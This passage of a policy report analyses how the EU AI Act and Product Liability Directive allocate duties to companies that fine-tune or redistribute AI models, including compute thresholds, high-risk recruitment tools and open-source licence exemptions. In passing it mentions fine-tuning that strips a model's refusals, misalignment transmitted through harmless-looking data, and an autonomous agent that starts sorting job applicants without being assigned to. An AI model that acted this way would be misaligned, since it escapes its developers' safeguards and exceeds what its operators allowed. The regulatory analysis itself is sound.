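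The company is also researching whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. If that worked, removing a model's refusals through fine-tuning would not be enough to make it dangerous, because the model would also lack the dangerous knowledge. The gpt-oss study gives some reason for caution. OpenAI had reduced certain biology data in pre-training, but Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the model's biology results.

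### Hosted fine-tuning and downloaded weights

A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service usually keeps the modified weights, so it can supervise the modification and later withdraw the result. According to Williams and colleagues, many developers already claim to monitor their customers' activity, and some limit how much fine-tuning customers can do.

Developers lose control over later modifications when they publish a model's weights. OpenAI acknowledges that open models pose different risks, because determined attackers can fine-tune them after release to bypass refusals or cause harm.

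| What the original developer can do | Fine-tuning through its service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before the modification | Vet the customer and inspect the data | Test for likely misuse, set licence terms or delay the release |
| During the modification | Monitor or stop the training | Nothing, unless the modifier cooperates |
| After the modification | Test the new version and withdraw access | Watch for public copies and reports of harm |

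This difference may also determine who has the legal duties. The European Commission may consider who controls the weights when deciding who modified a model, so a developer that keeps the weights may count as the modifier of its customers' versions. Those versions would then be part of its own model's lifecycle, and the one-third threshold would not apply. The developer would have to cover them in its documentation and, in the upper tier, in its risk assessment, however little compute the fine-tuning used. Under the Code, the developer would also have to complete a new assessment before offering a version if a deliberate change seriously undermined its earlier safety justification.

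This would be demanding for a service with thousands of customers, and the Commission might not go that far. The customer chooses the data and the purpose, so there is good reason to regard it as the modifier. For safety, though, the developer is much better placed to check the result. It could automatically run the same short behavioural test on every customer's version, whereas inspecting the training data would miss problems such as harmless-looking number sequences that can transmit misalignment.

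### Possible duties for original developers

The proposals of Williams and colleagues go further than the Code in several respects. They suggest that regulators could require original developers to:

- test which modifications could make the risk unacceptable, and take measures against them;
- monitor fine-tuning through an API, and report customers who make prohibited changes or revoke their access;
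- prevent modifications above a set size, such as 10% of the original compute, or conduct additional checks before allowing them;
- vet customers before letting them modify the model;
- build a buffer into their safety measures to allow for likely modifications;
- list prohibited modifications in their licences and enforce those terms;
- give modifiers the information they need about the model's capabilities and limitations.

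The 10% limit would cover some of the modifications that fall below the one-third threshold. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer would have to check or refuse modifications that use more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP. At present, a modifier can use more than three times that amount before passing the one-third threshold.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of these duties would be impractical for open-weight models. A developer can test a model before release, allow a larger safety margin and write licence terms, but it cannot vet or monitor the people who download the weights. Even on a hosted service, a customer may disguise harmful fine-tuning, and no developer can predict every modification.

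Strict duties could also lead developers to restrict modification too much. If a developer has to answer for everything that customers do to its model, its safest choice is to forbid most changes. That would hurt companies that adapt models for useful purposes and give the original developers more power over the market. Monitoring could also threaten privacy if developers have to keep users' conversations for long periods.

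If only original developers were regulated, the authorities could penalise a developer for poor safeguards but might also have no power to stop the company that removed them. Williams and colleagues add that a developer could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the developer itself is not allowed to do. The European Commission's guidelines would partly prevent this, because they treat a modification made on the original provider's behalf as the provider's own. They do not solve the problem of an independent modifier below the threshold.

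Despite these drawbacks, Williams and colleagues expect that regulating original developers will be necessary. They recommend explicitly requiring these developers to consider how others might modify a model when they assess its risks. Adding this requirement to the Code would be a modest change and would settle whether the assessment must cover ordinary fine-tuning as well as attacks.

### Original developers that exclude the EU

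An original developer can avoid responsibility under the AI Act by keeping its model out of the EU, but refraining from selling there is probably not enough. If it supplies the model to a company outside the EU that then brings it into the EU as part of a product, the European Commission still regards the original developer as the model's provider. To pass that role to the other company, the developer must clearly exclude distributing or using the model in the EU, including integrating it into AI systems intended for the EU market.

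Suppose an American developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it under a licence that forbids any use in the EU. A Spanish company ignores the licence and builds the unchanged model into a customer-service product. The Spanish company is now the provider of a model with systemic risk, although it used no training compute. Its duties cover the whole model because it made no modification to which they could be limited. It must evaluate and secure the model and document how the American developer trained it, probably without that developer's help. By contrast, a company that used 30% of the original compute to modify a similar model already available in the EU would normally have no duties as a model provider.

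The guidelines do not discuss a company that fine-tunes a model whose developer has excluded the EU, then publishes the new weights there without building them into a system. If the company used less than a third of the original compute, the one-third rule would not make it the provider, and the original developer could point to its exclusion of the EU. The Commission would probably still treat the company as the provider because it brought the model into the EU. The Commission says it wants all general-purpose models used in the EU to comply with the Act, which would be hard to achieve if nobody were responsible for this one.

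## Fine-tuners in high-risk uses, and liability for harm

The one-third rule concerns only the duties attached to general-purpose models. Two other sets of rules apply however little compute a company has used. The AI Act also regulates AI systems by purpose, and its high-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. The EU's Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers, including software makers, pay for certain kinds of harm.

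Suppose a firm of twenty people fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter open model from the earlier examples on 20 million tokens of past job applications and hiring decisions, and sells the result as a tool that ranks applicants. The fine-tuning takes 8.4 × 10^18 FLOP, about 0.00013% of the original compute, and the firm would need 250,000 times as much data to reach a third. The firm is therefore not the provider of the model under the one-third rule, but it is the provider of a high-risk AI system, because it built a system for recruitment and put it on the market under its own name.

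### Three routes to becoming the provider

Article 25 of the Act covers companies that start from a system someone else has already put on the market. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives three ways in which such a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
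- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

The change-of-purpose rule would apply to the screening firm if it had started from a finished chat assistant instead of downloaded weights. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that uses a prompt template to send CVs to a general-purpose system through an API and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without training anything.

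The other two routes mainly affect the firm's customers. A recruitment agency that resells the tool under its own brand becomes the provider, though a contract can allocate the obligations differently. In another of Schnurr's cases, a retailer buys a tool that the vendor has assessed for use in ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. If the vendor did not anticipate these changes in its assessment, they probably amount to a substantial modification.

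Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might just lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, or it might retrain the tool every year on the latest twelve months of applications, which could shift its accuracy for different demographic groups. The classification depends largely on whether the change was foreseen in the original assessment. Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice. If the screening firm includes yearly retraining in its assessment, it does more work at the start, but its customers are less likely to become providers.

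Lawyers also disagree about whether casual use of a general chatbot makes a company a provider. Hacker and Holweg argue that it does as soon as the HR department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, even if a person checks the result. Schnurr thinks the company's status is less clear when staff rank candidates themselves and use a general assistant only to summarise or compare CVs. He warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. The strict reading protects applicants better in theory, but few HR departments would carry out a conformity assessment for such brief use of a chatbot.

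On 19 May 2026, the European Commission released draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). In June, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and responsibilities along the value chain.

### The provider's duties

The provider of a high-risk system must do much more than document it. The screening firm would have to:

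- identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and reduce them;
- use training and test data that meet quality criteria, and look for and correct biases that could lead to discrimination;
- keep technical documentation and logs, and give customers instructions for use;
- make the tool accurate, robust and secure, and design it so that people can oversee it;
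- run a quality management system, assess the tool's conformity before selling it, and register it in an EU database;
- monitor the tool after sale and report serious incidents.

The firm can assess a recruitment tool itself, without an outside body. Small companies may use a simplified form for the documentation, and their quality management can be proportionate to their size, but the required level of protection stays the same. These duties are the minimum safety requirements for developers of high-risk systems. The model the twenty-person firm started from was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which presumably puts it in the lower tier, so the firm would have to do more to reduce risk than the model's developer.

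The firm can check its own 20 million tokens for bias, but not the 15 trillion that the original developer used. Article 25 addresses such gaps by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, it therefore requires the developer of the open model to have a written agreement with the screening firm. This seems impractical when thousands of companies download a model without contacting its developer. The licence may be the only agreement between them, and it is unlikely to oblige the developer to help.

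### The 2026 amendments and the later dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It left the three routes unchanged but strengthened the duties of original providers and suppliers.

When another company becomes the provider under Article 25, the original provider no longer has that role for the system but must cooperate with the new provider. Under the amendments, this cooperation includes supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The amendments also explicitly list AI models among the supplies that require a written agreement.

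Companies that breach these cooperation duties now face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, the same limits that apply to other breaches of the high-risk rules. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so the screening firm could be fined up to €60,000 if its turnover is €2 million.

An original provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The two businesses that Endal and colleagues describe, the IT firm and Unique AI, both rule out high-risk uses of their products. A customer that ignores the exclusion can still become the provider, but has no right to the original provider's help under this rule.

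The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, to stand-alone systems for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The Parliament and the Council justified the delay by citing late technical standards and member states that had not yet set up their authorities.

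Systems already on the market by these dates are exempt from the high-risk requirements until their design changes significantly. If the screening firm lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting those requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a deadline to comply, 2 August 2030. This gives firms an incentive to release early and then avoid improvements. A firm that fine-tunes its system again could lose this exemption, but the amending law does not specify whether a new round of fine-tuning counts as a significant design change.

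### Product liability for software

The high-risk rules are meant to prevent harm, while liability determines who pays when it happens. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products even if they were not at fault. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the legislators corrected in May 2026. Member states have until 9 December to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

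The directive treats software as a product. Its recitals, in the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), include cloud software and count the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The screening firm is therefore the manufacturer of its tool, and it is also liable for defective components it builds in, which probably include the open model. The recitals name AI systems but not models, so it is less certain that model weights alone are a product.

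The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. Discrimination, privacy infringements and purely financial losses do not qualify by themselves, so an applicant the tool rejects because of her ethnic origin cannot claim under the directive for the discrimination.

The result could be different if the tool wrongly reported that an applicant had a forklift licence, and the applicant was hired and injured a colleague while driving. The colleague could sue the firm, and the employer's failure to check the licence would not reduce the firm's liability.

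The colleague would normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the colleague need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court will presume it unless the firm proves otherwise. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. The AI Act's high-risk requirements could count as such rules once they apply, so postponing them also makes it harder for injured people to prove their claims.

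The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university published the original model on those terms, the injured colleague could claim from the screening firm but not from the university, even if the defect came from pre-training. But when a company publishes weights free of charge to attract customers to its paid services, the release may well count as commercial, in which case the company could share liability with the firm.

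### When a modifier counts as a manufacturer

Under a separate rule in the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as a manufacturer. This could apply to a recruitment agency that fine-tunes the firm's finished tool on its own data and resells it.

Under the directive, a modification is substantial if product safety law treats it as substantial. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions, regardless of the amount of compute used. It must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

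Modifiers have a defence if they prove that the defect relates to a part of the product that their modification did not affect. This is easier to prove for a machine than for a neural network, because fine-tuning can change every parameter in the network. The best evidence would probably be that the original model gives the same faulty answer.

An open licence expressly permits modification, and the directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. Read literally, the directive could make a commercial developer of an open model responsible for every fine-tuned version, while someone who only modifies the model would not count as a manufacturer under this rule. The legislators almost certainly did not intend that, but courts may have to decide how much consent a general licence gives.

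### Matching "new provider" with "new manufacturer"

Hacker and Holweg want the same test to apply under both laws, so that a modifier who becomes a provider under the AI Act also becomes a manufacturer under the directive. The directive relies on product safety law to define a substantial modification, and its recitals mention the General Product Safety Regulation. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's definition should apply instead, because the Act is the more specific safety law for AI. Companies would then need only one assessment.

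The argument is convincing for high-risk systems, which the Act's definition was written for, but it goes beyond the law for general-purpose models. The definition depends on whether a change was foreseen in the initial conformity assessment, and general-purpose models do not undergo one. Hacker and Holweg therefore extend the definition by analogy and apply their own hybrid test of compute and risk. A court could instead conclude that the Act sets no threshold for modified models and use the directive's own definition.

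A company that uses very little compute to remove a commercial model's safeguards could then be a manufacturer without being a provider under the one-third rule. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge elsewhere that a modifier may be a manufacturer whether or not it is a provider. Applying the one-third threshold to liability would be a mistake, because almost no fine-tuner would then count as a manufacturer through modification.

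The rejected applicant would have to rely on national law. Hacker and Holweg explain that liability for discrimination does not depend on fault, but that the EU's anti-discrimination directives, which date from the 2000s, do not specify who is liable when several companies contributed to an AI system. They would hold the original developer of a substantially modified model liable only if the original model gives the same or very similar discriminatory results.

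For defamation and most other harms, the injured person usually has to prove fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it.

### Effects on safety

Liability encourages companies to test their products even when the use is not high-risk. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Researchers published findings on emergent misalignment in 2025, so a firm that never tested its fine-tuned model for it would struggle to use this defence. The incentive is weaker for a small firm if its product could cause more damage than the firm can pay for.

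Neither law deals well with the misuse of a general model or the loss of control over one. The high-risk rules depend on the system's purpose, and a general chatbot or coding assistant may have no listed purpose. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes one of the most advanced models on hate speech. The resulting chatbot is not a high-risk system, and if the organisation does not count as the model's provider, nobody has to assess or reduce the added risk.

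Autonomous agents make the problem harder. An agent with access to a company's systems might start sorting job applicants without being assigned that task. Schnurr considers Article 25's change-of-purpose rule poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. Systems that each passed their own assessment can also cause harm when they interact. In his hospital example, a planned update to a surgical risk-scoring tool disrupts an unmodified ward alarm that relies on its scores.

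The directive compensates only natural persons, so if someone uses a modified model to break into a company's network, the company has no claim under it. People whose private data the attacker destroys could claim, but they would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused their loss. The developer would probably argue that a criminal attack is not a reasonably foreseeable use.

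The 2026 amendments require safeguards against one kind of misuse, whatever the system's purpose. From 2 December 2026, companies may not market an AI system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has reasonable safeguards. The recitals suggest measures such as filtering the training data and training the model to refuse. The rule applies to a fine-tuner's system regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning used. The amendments contain no similar rule for systems that help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

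## The open-source exemption: who qualifies and what it removes

The screening firm in the recruitment example started from an open model, and it would help the firm to know how the original developer trained and tested that model. The AI Act may not require the developer to write any of this down. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) free the provider of an openly licensed general-purpose model from three duties, provided that the model does not have systemic risk:

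- keeping technical documentation for the authorities, which covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, according to the European Commission;
- writing separate documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems, with details such as its intended tasks, its technical requirements and the origin of its training data;
- appointing an authorised representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

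Article 54 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the representative to check that the provider has met its duties and to keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. An American or Chinese developer that qualifies for the exemption does not need a representative, so nobody inside the EU has to make these checks.

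An exempt provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The policy must include finding and respecting notices by which rights holders refuse to let others mine their works for data. Article 53 also still requires the provider to cooperate with the authorities, so the Commission can ask it for information, but the provider may have no documentation ready.

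### Reasons for the exemption

Recital 102 of the Act gives two reasons for the exemption. Open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and a provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information has already been very transparent. The European Commission uses the transparency argument to explain why the exemption covers documentation in particular.

Anyone can run and study a downloaded model, but the weights do not reveal which texts the developer used or whether it respected copyright. The European Commission's *Recital 104* gives this as the reason for keeping the copyright policy and training summary requirements. The same reasoning would apply to the developer's safety tests and the compute it used, which the weights do not reveal either, but the exemption removes the requirement to document them.

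No part of the exemption applies to a model with systemic risk. Under Recital 104, an open licence and a transparent model are not sufficient reasons to excuse the provider of such a model. The provider must supply the documentation and appoint the representative, as well as meet the safety duties of Article 55.

### Separate exemptions for systems and components

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists two further open-source exemptions, in Articles 2(12) and 25(4). Neither covers a general-purpose model as such, although people often cite Article 2(12) as if it did.

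Article 2(12) concerns AI systems, such as a finished chat application with a user interface. It exempts openly licensed systems from the Act, except for high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as chatbots and tools for making deepfakes. Hartnett (2024) points out in *State of Open*, a report for the industry body OpenUK, that a prohibited system remains prohibited whatever its licence.

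Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exemption surprisingly limited. It removes few obligations because most of the Act's requirements for systems apply to the three groups the exemption excludes. The European Commission states that all other systems face no requirements anyway, and that it estimated their share at 85% when it prepared the Act. If the screening firm published its recruitment tool under an open licence, the tool would still be high-risk and the firm would keep all of a provider's duties.

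In the AI Act Service Desk's current text, Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of open-source components from needing a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The developer of an open model that can only transcribe speech could therefore use this exemption, but Moonshot could not use it for Kimi K2.5.

An exempt developer does not have to write the standard documentation for companies that integrate its model. But once Article 25 applies, the developer will need a written agreement with any of those companies that builds a high-risk system. A company that uses the same model in a product that is not high-risk is not entitled to such an agreement.

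### Conditions on the licence

A developer qualifies only if its licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model. If one of these rights is missing, the exemption does not apply. The European Commission explains in its guidelines how it understands each right:

- Access means that anyone can obtain the model without paying. The developer may verify who its users are for security reasons, but it may not unfairly exclude people, for example because of their country of origin.
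- Use means that the developer will not rely on its intellectual property to restrict or charge for what people do with the model.
- Modification means that anyone can change the model without paying or meeting other conditions.
- Distribution means that people can pass on the original or a changed version, including under a closed licence.

A qualifying licence may require credit for the original developer, and it may require anyone who distributes the model to use the same or comparable terms (copyleft). According to the Commission, a licence does not qualify if it limits use to non-commercial or research purposes, bans redistribution, sets restrictions that depend on the number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

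As an exception to the rule on free use, a licence may forbid applications that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A ban on using a model to develop biological weapons would surely be allowed, but not a ban on using it to build competing products, because that protects the developer's business. A ban on all medical uses is harder to judge, since it would prevent some dangerous applications along with many harmless ones.

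This exception lets a developer prohibit dangerous modifications in its licence without losing the exemption. The prohibition is optional, however, and has little effect on someone who already intends to break the law.

### Payment and public information

The exemption also excludes components that are provided for a price or "otherwise monetised", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 103*. There is an exception for transactions between microenterprises, which under EU rules have fewer than ten staff. On a strict reading, the recital would exclude many companies that publish a model and sell services around it, because it mentions technical support and software platforms as forms of monetisation.

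The Commission reads the recital more generously. In its guidelines, paid support counts as monetisation only if users have to buy it or the model would not work without it. A developer may sell optional support, extensions and premium versions with more advanced features. Dual licensing, in which academics use the model free of charge and businesses pay, counts as monetisation, as does offering the model only on the developer's own website in return for payment or alongside paid advertisements. A company that publishes its weights and also sells access through an API can still qualify, because customers are free to run the model themselves.

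Recital 103 lets a developer use personal data to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability without losing the exemption, but the Commission's guidelines allow only processing that is strictly limited to security and brings no commercial gain. A developer that requires people to give their contact details before downloading a model, and then uses those details for marketing, would lose the exemption.

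Finally, the developer must publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model. The usage information must cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs to build it into a system. An exempt developer therefore still publishes part of the information it would otherwise have had to give integrators. It does not have to publish the training code, the data, the test results or the amount of compute.

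### MIT, Apache, Llama and Kimi

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences easily meet the conditions. The MIT licence lets people do almost anything with the software if they keep the copyright notice and the licence text, a condition that also appears in *Modified MIT License*, a copy of Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2. Apache 2.0 also requires anyone who distributes a changed version to mark the changed files, and its patent licence ends if the user sues over patents in the software. These terms are normal for open-source software, and none of them depends on who the user is or how much they earn.

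Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence with one added clause, which a commenter quotes in the forum thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. The clause requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in their user interface. It also covers products based on modified versions, so a company in Cursor's position cannot avoid it by retraining the model.

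When Moonshot used the same clause for Kimi K2, satvikpendem, a commenter on Hacker News, objected that the model was "not open source". Another user compared the clause to two terms in Meta's Llama licence. One requires products to display "Built with Llama", and the other requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence, which Meta can refuse.

The two companies' clauses have different effects under the guidelines, although they look similar. A company above Meta's threshold has no right to use Llama until Meta agrees, and Meta can charge for this. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include almost exactly this one, a requirement to get an additional licence above a certain number of monthly users. Very few companies have 700 million users, but this does not help Meta, because the test concerns the rights that the licence grants, and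 this licence does not grant them to everyone.

A company above Moonshot's threshold can continue to use Kimi K2.5 without permission or payment, as long as it names the model. The guidelines permit conditions that ensure attribution, and Legal AIR's *Is Open Source AI exempt from transparency requirements?* notes that a licence requiring users to name the original supplier can still count as open.

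Kimi K2.5's licence probably qualifies for the exemption, though neither the Commission nor a court has decided the point. The licence requires only larger users to display the model's name prominently on their commercial products. If Moonshot required this of every user, it would be easier to regard the duty as attribution, and it would be strange if Moonshot lost the exemption because it excused smaller users. The opposing argument is still reasonable, because the Commission's list of disqualifying terms refers to usage restrictions triggered by user numbers in general and mentions an additional licence only as an example. A prominent name on a commercial product is also closer to advertising than to the line in a credits file that programmers usually mean by attribution.

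Moonshot's next licence, for Kimi K3, does not qualify for the exemption because it requires a separate commercial licence for a specific use, which the guidelines rule out. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that businesses offering models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if they and their affiliates earn more than $20 million in twelve months. Willison adds that Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight" and does not describe the licence as open source.

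The table applies only the licence conditions. To qualify, a model must also meet the conditions on payment and public information, and must not be in the upper tier.

| Licence | Main conditions | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Keep the copyright and licence notices | Qualifies |
| Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices and mark changed files | Qualifies |
| Kimi K2.5 | Keep the notices; large commercial products display the model's name | Probably qualifies |
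| Llama | Display "Built with Llama"; separate licence above 700 million monthly users | Does not qualify |
| Kimi K3 | Separate agreement for large businesses that host models | Does not qualify |

### Disputes about the open-source label

Open-source organisations mostly welcome the exemptions but stress that many obligations remain. Linux Foundation Europe presents the exemptions as recognition of what open source contributes to research and the economy. In August 2025, Hugging Face's community site published *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a practical guide to help developers work out which duties still apply.

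inno3's *Open Source and AI*, by a French consultancy, criticises the Act from two directions. It considers the relief largely formal, because open developers keep the copyright and training-summary duties. It also finds the Act's definition of open source "minimalist", because the definition guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical chance of reproducing the model.

Kimi K2.5 illustrates the complaint about the definition. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, found the weights of the finished model but no training code and no weights for the base model, according to its entry *Kimi K2.5*. Neither omission disqualifies a model from the exemption in Article 53(2). The 2024 definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does require the training code, along with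 detailed information about the data. The Initiative is also stricter than the Commission on licences, since it does not accept restrictions on fields of use, even for safety.

Whether a model counts as open source now affects its developer's legal obligations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said the exemptions were for "true open source models". A developer that calls its model open source but restricts large users does not qualify under the Act. If it relies on the exemption anyway and writes no documentation, it breaches Article 53. If the exemption also required developers to publish their data, those that could not do so would have less reason to choose an unrestricted licence.

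### A modifier that publishes its weights or keeps them closed

Suppose a company trains the earlier 70-billion-parameter model on another 6 trillion tokens. The training uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of the original compute, so the company becomes the provider of the modified model. Total compute is 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which leaves the model in the lower tier. The company's duties now depend on how it releases the modified model.

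| Duty | Weights published under an open licence | Weights kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of the changes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that integrate the model | No | Yes |
| Authorised representative, if outside the EU | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy for the new training data | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the new training data | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risk | No | No |

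Publishing the weights saves the company some work, though less than it appears from the table. The company still has to publish usage information to qualify for the exemption, and the documentation it avoids would have covered only its modification. Once the weights are public, the company also can't withdraw the model if somebody finds a dangerous fault.

A modified model qualifies for the exemption only if it is itself released openly, even if the original was open. Cursor does not release the weights of Composer 2, so it cannot rely on the licence of Kimi K2.5, the model it modified, to claim the exemption. Publishing a modified model does not always make it exempt either. Meta's terms still apply to modified Llama models, including the special rule for companies with more than 700 million users. A company that modifies Llama cannot grant those companies a right it does not have, so its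 version fails the same test as the original.

The Commission's guidelines do not settle whether the exemption covers a closed version of a model when the developer also releases an open one. The Commission allows a developer to sell premium versions alongside an open model, and it treats all versions from the same large pre-training run as a single model. Together, these positions could extend the exemption to a closed premium version whose weights nobody outside the company can examine, which would defeat the transparency argument in recital 102. The Commission would do better to apply the conditions to each version.

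The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a company that modifies such a model and counts as its provider has the same duties whether it publishes the model or keeps it closed.

### Safety duties and the 2023 negotiations

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) do not remove any duty to assess or reduce risk, although critics of open models sometimes assume that the Act excuses these models from safety rules. The lower tier contains no such duty for open or closed models, so publishing the weights of a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP does not reduce the safety work the Act requires. The lack of safety duties results from the 10^25 threshold and the one-third rule, and repealing the exemption would not change it.

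The exemption may still weaken safety indirectly. An exempt provider does not have to record its evaluation results for the authorities, so it has less incentive to test carefully. It must publicly describe the model's limitations, but a general warning that the model can make mistakes might be enough, and the guidelines do not require any particular test.

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a text that exempted openly licensed AI components but expressly excluded foundation models, the term legislators then used for general-purpose AI models. It would have required every provider of a foundation model, open or closed, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. This would have set a minimum safety standard for all such models, but it would also have burdened many small developers whose models pose little danger. A later draft, which appears in Algolia's *Article 2*, exempted AI systems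 instead of components, in words close to the present Article 2(12). In the compromise of December 2023, the negotiators limited the risk duties to models with systemic risk and gave open models below that level a separate exemption from documentation duties.

### The missing compute figure

The exemption has a practical effect on modifiers, who need the original model's training compute to apply the one-third rule. Other providers must record this figure for the authorities, though they do not have to share it with modifiers. An exempt provider does not have to record it at all, so the AI Office cannot simply look it up either.

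A downstream company can complain to the AI Office when a provider breaks the Act, but it has no grounds to complain when a provider uses the exemption correctly. The estimate for Composer 2 was possible only because Moonshot chose to publish its token counts.

A modifier seldom needs the exact figure. If it trains a dense model on 100 billion tokens, it stays below the one-third threshold as long as the original developer used more than 300 billion. A common rule of thumb for efficient training, about 20 tokens per parameter, suggests that the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on at least 1.4 trillion tokens. The company can document this reasoning and be fairly confident, even if it never learns that the true number was 15 trillion. Any original training it overlooks makes its own share look larger than it is, so the estimate errs on the side of caution.

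The estimate becomes harder for larger modifications. A company that trains the same model on a trillion tokens has to show that the original developer used more than 3 trillion. The rule of thumb is no longer enough, so the company needs other evidence, such as a statement from the developer or a comparison with similar models. If it has none and cannot make an estimate, the Commission's much lower fallback value applies, and the company becomes a provider after using less than 7% of the true original compute.

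The Commission could easily close this gap by asking exempt developers to include the amount of compute they used in the usage information they publish. Every developer already has to know this figure roughly, because it must notify the Commission if the total passes 10^25 FLOP. Publishing it would take one line and reveal little that competitors could not estimate themselves. Legislators may have to make the change, because Article 53(2) mentions weights, architecture and usage but not compute, and a developer could object that compute falls under none of these.

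## Open-weight models above the systemic-risk threshold and the first enforcement

The developer of an openly licensed model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP gets no exemption and owes the same safety duties as OpenAI or Google. These duties are the only part of the AI Act's rules for models that requires a follower to assess and reduce risk. Their effect depends on how many followers have passed the threshold and whether the Commission enforces the duties.

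### Which open-weight models exceed 10^25 FLOP

The research group Epoch AI estimates the training compute of AI models, where possible from details that their developers publish. In a review with data up to mid-2025, it listed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Most are closed, but at least four have published weights.

A newer Epoch AI table comparing open and closed models puts many leading open-weight models from the following months below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer models, close to the 6.0 × 10^24 calculated earlier from Moonshot's reports. The table below combines the two sets of estimates and adds two newer models, whose figures are calculated from other sources.

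| Open-weight model | First released | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
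| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | about 9.4 × 10^24 for pre-training |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | probably above 10^25 |

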